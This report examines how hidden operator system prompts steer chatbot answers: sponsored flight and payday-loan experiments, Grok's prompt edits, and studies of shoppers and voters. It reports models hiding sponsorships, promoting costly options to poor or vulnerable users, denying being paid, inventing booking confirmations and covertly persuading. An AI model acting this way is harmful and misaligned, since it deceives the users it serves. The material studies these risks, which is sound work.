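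## Operators' hidden instructions and what they change

The model receives an operator's system prompt in every conversation, whatever the user asks and whether or not the chatbot searches the web. A publisher who wants to steer the chatbot needs its search to return their page, and even then the model may ignore the page.

### Why a few lines can change every answer

The operator's software stores the system prompt as ordinary text and places a copy at the start of each new conversation. If the furniture shop edits the text at noon, a customer who starts a conversation a minute later gets answers based on the new version. The model stays the same. One person can edit the prompt or change it back in a few minutes, whereas retraining the model would mean adjusting the billions of numbers it learned from its training text and then checking what else had changed.

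These lines have so much influence because model makers train their models to rank an operator's instructions above a user's, as OpenAI's published rules do. Operators have good reasons to want this. A shop doesn't want customers to talk its assistant into a 90% discount, and a children's tutor should stay suitable for children even when a child asks otherwise. But the same training also leads the model to rank a sponsor's line above the user's instructions, and the model usually can't check why the operator wrote it.

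The same fact, worded the same way, can affect a chatbot's answers differently when it comes from the operator instead of the user. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models on 50 demographic groups, putting the same information, such as a person's religion, in either the system prompt or the user's message. All six models described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. When the models ranked who should receive scarce resources, putting the information in the system prompt could also move their rankings further from those they produced without that information. The study didn't involve sponsors.

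The model maker writes the first part of the prompt, the operator adds its own, and an outside developer may add another. Neumann and colleagues point out that each of them may see only its own part, so the furniture shop might not know every instruction its assistant follows. Asking the assistant what its instructions are is also unreliable. A prompt that Microsoft suggested to its business customers included an instruction to "respectfully decline" to reveal the model's rules.

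### One shop assistant with two prompts

Suppose the furniture shop sells two office chairs with the same adjustments and warranty, one from ErgoChair for $540 and one from a rival for $290. Alice tells the shop's assistant that she sits at a desk all day and asks which chair to buy. The prompts and answers below are invented.

| | Without a sponsor | With a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| **System prompt** | "Help customers choose a chair from our catalogue." | The same sentence, then "Try to guide customers towards ErgoChair, our partner." |
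| **Answer** | Recommends the $290 chair and mentions that ErgoChair's has the same adjustments for $540 | Recommends ErgoChair's chair for its adjustable lumbar support and gives the price |

The second answer contains only true statements, but it leaves out the cheaper chair and the partnership. Alice can't notice either omission unless she already knows about the missing fact or sees the first answer.

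The shop can cover all three phrasings of Alice's question with one sentence in its system prompt, whereas ErgoChair's agency needed three web pages. Nobody has to write a page, post on a forum or get anything into the top $k$. If 1,000 customers a day ask about chairs and the sentence raises ErgoChair's share of recommendations from 10% to 50%, the company gets 400 extra recommendations a day.

### Twenty-three models and a flight to Mumbai

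Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested whether real models behave like the invented assistant. They used 23 models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and had them recommend flights. Each trial of the main experiment had four steps:

1. The system prompt made the model an assistant on a flight-booking website and named three sponsoring airlines, which the researchers picked at random. One version asked it to "try to guide customers" towards these airlines.
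2. A customer asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai that day. The prompt also gave a detail about the customer, such as a job as a neurosurgeon or in a warehouse.
3. The model received two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored one cost $1,200–1,500 and the other cost $500–699.
4. The researchers recorded which flight the model recommended.

They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting. The prompt only suggested favouring the sponsors, so recommending the cheaper flight did not break an instruction. Two other wordings of the suggestion made no significant difference to the results.

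Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked to book it. The researchers counted how often the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway. They also used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the answer left out the sponsored flight's price or failed to mention the sponsorship. In a third experiment, a customer in financial trouble asked what to do, and the system prompt named two payday lenders as sponsors. Payday lenders offer small, short-term loans at very high cost.

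The table shows five of the newer models in the study. The rates, except those for the loans, are averages across customer types and reasoning settings. The two columns on hiding cover only answers in which the model brought up the sponsored flight.

| Model | Recommended the expensive flight | Interrupted a purchase | Hid the price | Hid the sponsorship | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
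| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 0% | 37% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 24% | 69% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 3% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 0% | 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 0% | 98% | 0–1% |

Some of these figures are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. Its results table lists interruption rates of 56–90% for Claude 4.5 Opus, depending on the setting, while the text gives 28–50%. The abstract's 94% for GPT-5.1 is the rate for one setting, with reasoning switched on, not the average.

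Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight least often and almost never promoted the lenders, yet it failed to disclose the sponsorship most often. It typically mentioned the sponsored flight and its price without extra praise, but didn't explain why it had brought the flight up. The system prompts neither required nor forbade disclosure, so nondisclosure was the models' default. An extra line asking for disclosure might have changed this a great deal, but the researchers didn't test one.

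It was mostly older models that hid the price. GPT-3.5 did so in 92% of cases and Claude 3 Haiku in 87%, while the average across all models was 21%. On average, models hid the sponsorship in 65% of cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops in any model's answers. But some models oversold the sponsored flight, and Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably than the customer's own choice about 95% of the time.

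The loan results are harder to excuse because the models were instructed to promote the lenders only when "necessary for the user's benefit", so they were all free to leave them out. The customers included someone who couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother and someone who had just gambled away their savings. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next still promoted a lender in every answer they gave with little or no reasoning. The models ranked differently in a milder version of the test, with sponsored study services and a maths problem, so a model that leaves out one kind of sponsor may still promote another. GPT-5.1 solved the problem and never mentioned a sponsor, while Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned one in 25% of answers and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%.

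### Richer customers and bigger commissions

On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of customers with signs of wealth and 48.6% of those without. But the two groups also had different reasons for travelling. The wealthy customers mostly wanted to attend a concert or see friends, while the others had family emergencies or trouble with a landlord, so the models could have been responding to the reason for the trip instead of the customer's income.

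A follow-up avoided this problem by stating how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the website would earn. Wu and colleagues described each model's choice with this equation:

$$\Pr[\text{sponsored}]=\sigma\left(\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s\right)$$

Here $c_s$ is the price of the sponsored flight, $c_n$ the price of the other one, $w$ the customer's wealth and $r$ the commission rate. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The parameter $\alpha$ is the model's basic leaning towards the sponsor, $\beta$ measures how much it responds to the customer's loss, and $\gamma$ measures how much it responds to the website's gain. The researchers rescaled the last two terms to make them comparable.

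If a sponsored flight costs $1,300 and another flight costs $600, the extra $700 is 140% of the wealth of a customer who has $500, but only 0.35% of the wealth of one who has $200,000. At a 10% commission, the website earns $130 when either customer books the sponsored flight.

Most models responded to the customer's loss, but less strongly and consistently to the commission. For Gemini 3 Pro, $\beta$ was 2.57 and $\gamma$ was 0.01. A sponsor apparently doesn't need to pay much, or even mention payment, because the models mainly react to the instruction itself. Despite their sensitivity to wealth, the models still recommended the expensive flight 21.4% of the time on average when the customer could afford only the cheaper one. Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning on, recommended the expensive flight to 93.3% of poorer customers who couldn't afford either flight.

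Operators can also use the prompt to protect customers, though this doesn't always work. Wu and colleagues kept the sponsor's line and added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the cheaper flight more often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Reasoning also had mixed effects. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight when it used extended thinking, so its 28% average implies a rate of about 56% without it. Across the models as a whole, reasoning made sponsored recommendations more common for wealthier customers.

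The paper reports no trials without a sponsor's line, so the 83% figure shows how often Grok recommended the expensive flight, not how much the line changed its answers. Most of the effect probably does come from the prompt, because a model should rarely recommend a similar flight at twice the price without one, and the researchers chose the sponsors at random. The lack of such trials is a more serious problem for the loans, since a model might mention payday lenders to someone short of rent even without a sponsor.

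### A repeat and some newer models

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments a month later. They tested two models from the original study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and added ten open models, which anyone can download. The open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%.

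The basic finding therefore holds for other models, but the exact rates depend on which model judges the answers. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 answers, and the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. Their first attempt gave only 4.7%, because the judging model reached its word limit before giving a verdict. Percentages from this kind of study are best read as rough estimates.

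The repeat study also reports, incorrectly, that its estimate of $\alpha$ for GPT-3.5, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86. The original figure is a probability, while 0.81 is the input to $\sigma$ and corresponds to a probability of about 69%. The two studies agree much better on the effect of customers' wealth. In the repeat, GPT-3.5 recommended the expensive flight to 10–15% of customers with $500 and 88–93% of those with $200,000, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

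The loan results were even worse than in the original. The open models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. But the researchers counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", including warnings against them. They checked 30 answers by hand and estimated that this method inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 answers are too few to support an estimate that precise.

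Customers could largely override the operator's suggestion to favour sponsors. When the customer asked for a neutral table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% on the open models and to zero on the OpenAI models. Telling the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors reduced them to 3.7% and 1.5%, respectively. A model can follow a customer's clear request here without violating the ranking of operators above users, because the operator had only made a suggestion. The researchers didn't test a firmer instruction. The table request also told the model to choose by price, so it would help less with a product such as a chair, where comfort matters and a sponsor has more to exaggerate.

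Companies have since replaced the models in both studies. The closest test of newer ones is *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models everyday tasks such as returning an Amazon order or clearing out an inbox. It put the models under six kinds of pressure, including an instruction or incentive to favour a sponsor, and checked each model's report to the user against a record of what it had done. Across all the tasks, Claude Opus 5 never misled the user, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.8%.

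These results suggest that the best new models are more honest with users, but Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the flight experiment. They don't give a separate rate for sponsorship, and a model could recommend an expensive flight without misreporting anything it did. A model can also resist a sponsor and still be dishonest. In one task, GLM 5.3 FlashX rejected the sponsor's instruction and then invented confirmation numbers for a return that had failed.

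All of these experiments are simulations. In live products, companies describe their advertising as labelled units, separate from the answer, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The paper found no publicly documented system that runs an open auction for sponsored content inside the generated text. But public documents would not reveal a private deal between a furniture shop and ErgoChair, so nobody knows how common such lines are.

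### Grok and the sources about Musk

The best public evidence of operators changing a live chatbot's answers comes from Grok, and most of it concerns politics. Elon Musk's company xAI both develops and operates Grok, which many people use on X, Musk's social network.

After xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the chatbot named the company's owner, Elon Musk, as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. When users asked who in America deserved the death penalty, it listed Donald Trump first. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI dealt with the second problem by adding a line to the system prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death-penalty cases. The company promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. Operators typically use system prompts this way, to quickly patch problems left over from training.

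Within days, users on X found another new line, which told Grok to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. They could read it because xAI had left the prompt open to inspection. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and its effect, and said the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. He said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk had not been involved.

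This instruction removed one side's evidence from the sources Grok could use. It didn't tell Grok to praise Musk or to deny anything. An answer based on the remaining sources could look like an honest summary of them, and a user who checked every citation would have found nothing wrong. After the reversal, Fortune asked Grok about Musk, and it replied, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation."

In April, Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X, and began replying that there was no clear answer. The Decoder found the same change in Grok 2 and Grok 3, even after rewording the question, and took it as a sign that Grok had been deliberately modified. A new prompt or search filter would explain a simultaneous change in two models better than retraining would. But nobody published a prompt instruction that would account for it, and a change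 in the posts that Grok's search returned could have had a similar effect.

### South Africa in every conversation

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things. The Decoder article *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that an employee had added a warning on the subject to the system prompt without approval. Grok repeated the claims until xAI disabled the instruction soon afterwards.

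Users noticed quickly because the replies were so out of place. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how people on X had by then spent months asking Grok to settle their arguments, so its mistakes appeared in public threads where anyone could compare them. The irrelevance also points to the system prompt as the cause, because a badly written line there can affect answers about anything, while a planted web page usually affects only answers on related subjects. A line restricted to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to notice.

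### July 2025 and the 41 questions

In June 2025, a user on X complained after Grok said that right-wing political violence in America tended to be more deadly. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the following weeks, xAI changed the prompt several times, and The Decoder gives this sequence:

| Date | What xAI did | What Grok wrote |
|---|---|---|
| By July 6 | Told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers | The left had been "associated with more violent incidents" since 2016 |
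| Early July | Apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction | Had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" |
| July 11 | Told Grok to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly | There are only two genders, three days after writing that there were "potentially infinite" ones |
| July 15 | Restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | |

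Users again noticed a slant after xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune on July 8 that some were accusing Grok of a new tilt to the right. It had told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Single answers like these prove little, but The New York Times tested Grok more systematically. Its reporters used xAI's programming interface to ask the chatbot 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked them under the system prompts xAI had used over time, which let them recreate Grok's earlier behaviour.

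FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that, by July 11, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about the government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" is vague, and the model has to interpret it based on its training, so xAI could change Grok's answers overnight but couldn't control exactly how they changed.

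Replaying old prompts is a good way to test their effect, because everything else can stay the same. The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Together, these results are strong evidence that the prompt caused much of the political slant in the public version. However, the reporters' interface may not have reproduced everything Grok receives on X, such as the posts around a question.

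When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk publicly wrote that he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his favourite concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). It is debatable whether steering is covert when the owner announces it. People who follow Musk closely would have known about the change, but most people who asked Grok that question the next day had no reason to know, and the answer didn't mention it.

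### Slants without an instruction

The programmer Simon Willison discovered that Grok 4, which xAI released in the same month, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question, as Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk, and so it searched for what Musk had said. xAI's explanation didn't involve an instruction to do this.

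If that account is right, the habit came from how training shaped the model's representation of itself, and search then supplied the opinions. It would not be covert steering, because nobody intended it. xAI responded by changing the system prompt. Such a change can fix a problem that the prompt didn't create, so a successful fix is weak evidence of where the problem came from.

Training can also tilt answers in directions that no company would request. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) by 2035, and varied which company the question mentioned. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the company was Google, its own maker, though an operator writing a hidden instruction would presumably have asked for a higher one.

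In August 2026, Grok posted false accusations against Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes the posts to prompt injection, and an IBTimes UK report from three days earlier describes how users exploited profile text on X. The posts looked as sudden and out of place as the ones about South Africa, but this time the instructions came from users, not xAI's staff.

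## Whether steered answers change choices and opinions

A hidden instruction can make a model recommend a $1,200 flight over a similar one that costs $600, but the airline earns money only if the customer books it. Two large experiments from 2026 tested whether people follow steered answers, and their results seem to conflict. In one, chatbots instructed to promote certain books got about a third of shoppers to choose a promoted book when they otherwise wouldn't have. In the other, a chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy for eight weeks changed its users' opinions very little.

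### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They expected to receive the book they picked, so they had a reason to choose well. The software randomly selected one in five of the displayed books to mark as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest. A reader who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

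Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Sponsored books came first in every version, but the chatbot's instructions and what the researchers told participants varied.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
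| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of sponsored choices. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points, with similar results across the five models. Wu and colleagues had shown that models usually follow instructions to favor a sponsor, and this experiment shows that customers often choose what the chatbot promotes.

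After the task, the researchers asked participants whether they had sensed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who had sensed no bias. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants sensed bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives a score of 17.9%. So most participants sensed no bias, but those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

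The chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, using superlatives or emotional language about them 96 percentage points more often than about the others. But disparaging the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. The chatbots rarely made false claims, but they often added caveats to books without sponsors or described them so flatly that they sounded unappealing. Because the chatbots chose their own techniques in each conversation, these correlations can't show that the caveats caused the choices. If they did, a furniture shop's assistant could sell Alice the ErgoChair mostly by sounding lukewarm about the rival's chair.

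Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered detection, but it also lost the sponsor many sales. The chatbot's lead over the neutral version shrank from 34 points to 14. To seem impartial, the models had to describe the other books properly and tailor fewer of their sponsored pitches to the reader. On average, descriptions of sponsored books went from 67 words longer than the others to 29 words longer. Differences in technique and wording statistically account for over 90% of the lost persuasion.

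Concealing the sales pitch therefore looks like a bad choice for a sponsor who only wants sales. Concealment eliminated more than half of the extra sponsored choices, while the share of participants who sensed bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. Even when the pitch was open, more than three-quarters of participants didn't notice it. Concealment makes more sense for a company that fears exposure by journalists or outside auditors.

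### How much the readers valued their books

After choosing a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. In each version, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. It is safer to say that steered readers valued their books about as little as other readers valued theirs.

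The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. Participants who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout changed their minds about as often as those who hadn't, so the labels apparently left out something they would have wanted to know.

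These percentages probably don't carry over to expensive purchases. The book cost the participants nothing, and the researchers asked them not to look it up elsewhere. Someone about to spend $540 on an office chair would be more likely to check reviews or ask a friend. But a real advertiser might do better than the study's sponsors, which were assigned at random, because it could pick the customers most likely to want its product.

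### Shopping with real money and outside the laboratory

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Participants used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used search, and the group with the customised ChatGPT spent over a euro more on average. Their purchases were not rated higher on Amazon, although ratings are a rough measure of quality. In one conversation about a plain black T-shirt, the chatbot suggested paying more for something "a little more premium". Zac and Gal report that participants didn't detect the manipulation, even though chatbot users trusted their assistant less than search users trusted theirs.

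The hidden instruction accounts for only part of the extra euro spent. Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending, apparently because they recommended established brands, while Amazon's own search favours bestsellers. Nobody had told them to do this, so it isn't covert steering.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants chose between two products, with no real purchase, and GPT-4 subtly favoured one product. The researchers estimate that 36% of participants would have switched if the chatbot had favoured the other product. This is close to the 34-point effect on book choices, though the two figures measure slightly different things. In the two-product experiment, 61% of participants noticed the steering, perhaps because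 favouritism is easier to spot with so few options. The chatbot still influenced those who noticed, but less strongly than those who didn't.

People also seem to act on chatbots' recommendations in everyday life. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracked a panel's web browsing and found that after a chatbot mentioned a brand, users tended to search for it or visit its website or a retailer's, even if they had no recorded interest in similar brands beforehand. But the study is observational, so something else in the same session could have prompted both the mention and the search or visit. It also covers all brand mentions and can't distinguish the steered ones.

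### What "Sponsored" labels do

Labelling advertisements in a chatbot's answers only helps people who notice the label. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers to everyday requests, such as planning a trip or writing a cover letter. They gave 179 people a version with no advertising, with unlabelled advertising, or with advertising marked by a small blue "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained it. About half of the people with labelled advertisements didn't notice the link, and only a handful clicked it.

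More people asked the chatbot about the products it kept mentioning, or told it to stop. This didn't always help. One participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The participant later commented, "It LIED to me".

On GPT-4o, the better of the two models in the study, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements. Some mistook links to sponsored products for references. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one on every quality rated, so the label made people more wary. But each group had only about 30 people, and the chatbot advertised in every reply where it could, which would make the advertising easier to notice than in a typical product.

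Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, write that ads in chatbot responses influenced people's choices about products. The study is better evidence about whether people notice such ads than about whether the ads change their choices. It didn't measure purchases, and its evidence of influence comes from what participants said and how they rated the chatbot. Twenty-one people said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but they came from all the groups, including the one that saw no ads.

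The book experiment gives a more direct test of labels. The labels came with an advance warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower than without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the labels may have helped a fair amount or not at all. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to the two versions, because Salvi and colleagues tested the unlabelled one in January and the labelled one in February.

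The result shows that labels are not a complete remedy, because 55.5% is still about twice the rate with a neutral chatbot. The researchers suggest that participants saw the word "Sponsored" on a book without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. The low detection score of 35.1% is consistent with this explanation, but some participants may have read the labels and not considered an openly sponsored recommendation biased.

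Labels on political messages have given similar results. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labeling a message as written by an AI or by a human expert did not change how much it persuaded them, even though most believed the label.

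Warning people that the chatbot is biased may work better than a "Sponsored" label. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Participants who first read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their side were harder to persuade. Such a warning gives people a reason to distrust everything the chatbot tells them, whereas a "Sponsored" label marks one product. It may also lead them to discount accurate information, since ChatGPT was used to correct misconceptions in this study.

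### Eight weeks of quiet argument about basic income

Chatbots can change people's political opinions in conversations about politics. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. A large study in *Science* that year found that long conversations with a lot of information worked best. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models also outperform campaign advertisements. In all these experiments, however, the researchers arranged the political conversation.

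In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers had built the chatbot on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants used it normally for four weeks, which gave them time to get used to it and trust it.

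For the next eight weeks, 1,422 participants had a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction in its system prompt to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The model was told to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else kept the unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

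The researchers used standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers differ, to measure the change. They also calculated how the change would affect a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month.

| | Hidden argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

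The hidden argument's effect on the full scale was barely statistically significant, and its effect on the vote was indistinguishable from zero. One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument.

Most participants rarely discussed topics that might lead the chatbot to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of those with the hidden line had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested questions about money to every participant's chatbot, which nearly doubled the share. Even so, 40% of those with the hidden line never encountered the subject, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

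The hidden line changed participants' opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of basic income. Participants whose chatbot had the line rated the chatbot as more biased, by 0.12 standard deviations, and as trying harder to persuade them, by 0.13. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages.

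The covert steering was also not especially discreet, given how little it changed opinions. Participants rated the open conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a conversation on a neutral subject. For both the covert steering and the open conversation, the increase in perceived bias was about three and a half times the change in opinion. The comparison is rough because one rating covers weeks of use and the other a single conversation.

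### The effect on people the argument reached

The average of 0.034 includes everyone who had the hidden line, including those who never saw an argument. To estimate the effect on the people it reached, Velez and colleagues divided the average by their share. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden line raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who saw any mention of basic income, partly because some mentions didn't argue that side.

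Suppose the line had no effect on the other 49%. If $E$ is its average effect on the people it reached, then:

$$0.034=0.51\times E+0.49\times 0$$

$$E=\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.067$$

The researchers report 0.068 because they used unrounded figures. The division spreads the total change in opinion over 51% of people instead of everyone. If mentions that didn't argue the assigned side also changed some minds, the true effect per person reached would be smaller, because the same total would be spread over more people.

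The open conversation had about 10.5 times the effect of the hidden argument. About a factor of 2 comes from the hidden argument reaching only half the participants. The remaining factor of about 5 is the ratio of the open conversation's effect (0.36) to the hidden argument's effect among people who saw it (0.068).

One likely reason is that a passing remark has much less influence than a conversation about the subject. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation with the hidden line, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

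The timing also favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, while someone with the hidden line might have seen its argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to make the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure but still well below 0.36. People choose when to talk about money, so this comparison isn't randomised. The researchers also cancelled a later survey that would have shown how long the open conversation's effect lasted.

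Repeated attempts at persuasion didn't seem to make the hidden line more effective. The researchers used each participant's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the hidden line didn't change their opinions any more than it changed the other group's.

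The experiment may overstate or understate what a real campaign could achieve. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so a real campaign on a more familiar issue might achieve even less. But they also deliberately kept the hidden line restrained and didn't train the model to be more persuasive. A company willing to take more risks could use a stronger line and train the model to persuade. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more careful. The experiment also didn't test slanted sources, such as the web pages that campaigns write for chatbots.

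### Why shoppers moved and voters didn't

An obvious explanation for the conflicting results is that shoppers ask for a recommendation. Everyone who asks the sponsored assistant for a book gets a steered answer, whereas someone with a hidden political chatbot may ask about recipes and spreadsheets for weeks without getting one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. On this account, the results differ mostly because shoppers were more likely to receive the message.

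Usage data suggest that people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own chatbot, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

If the explanation is right, a secretly slanted chatbot should change political opinions once people ask it about the subject. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this with 299 Democrats and Republicans. All had to consult a chatbot about obscure political subjects and about how to divide a city's spare money among four services. Some chatbots had a hidden liberal or conservative slant, and the participants who used them generally moved towards that slant. After talking to the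 conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

The liberal chatbot moved people no further than the neutral one on subjects that liberals tend to support. About 54% of participants with a slanted chatbot recognised its bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, but the groups were too small to settle the question. They used GPT-3.5, a much older model, and measured only the immediate effect.

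Velez and colleagues ran a similar test on their own chatbot before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with it, and for some participants the model had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. The table compares the results of this test with those on basic income.

| Experiment | Did people set out to discuss the subject? | Effect in standard deviations |
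|---|---|---|
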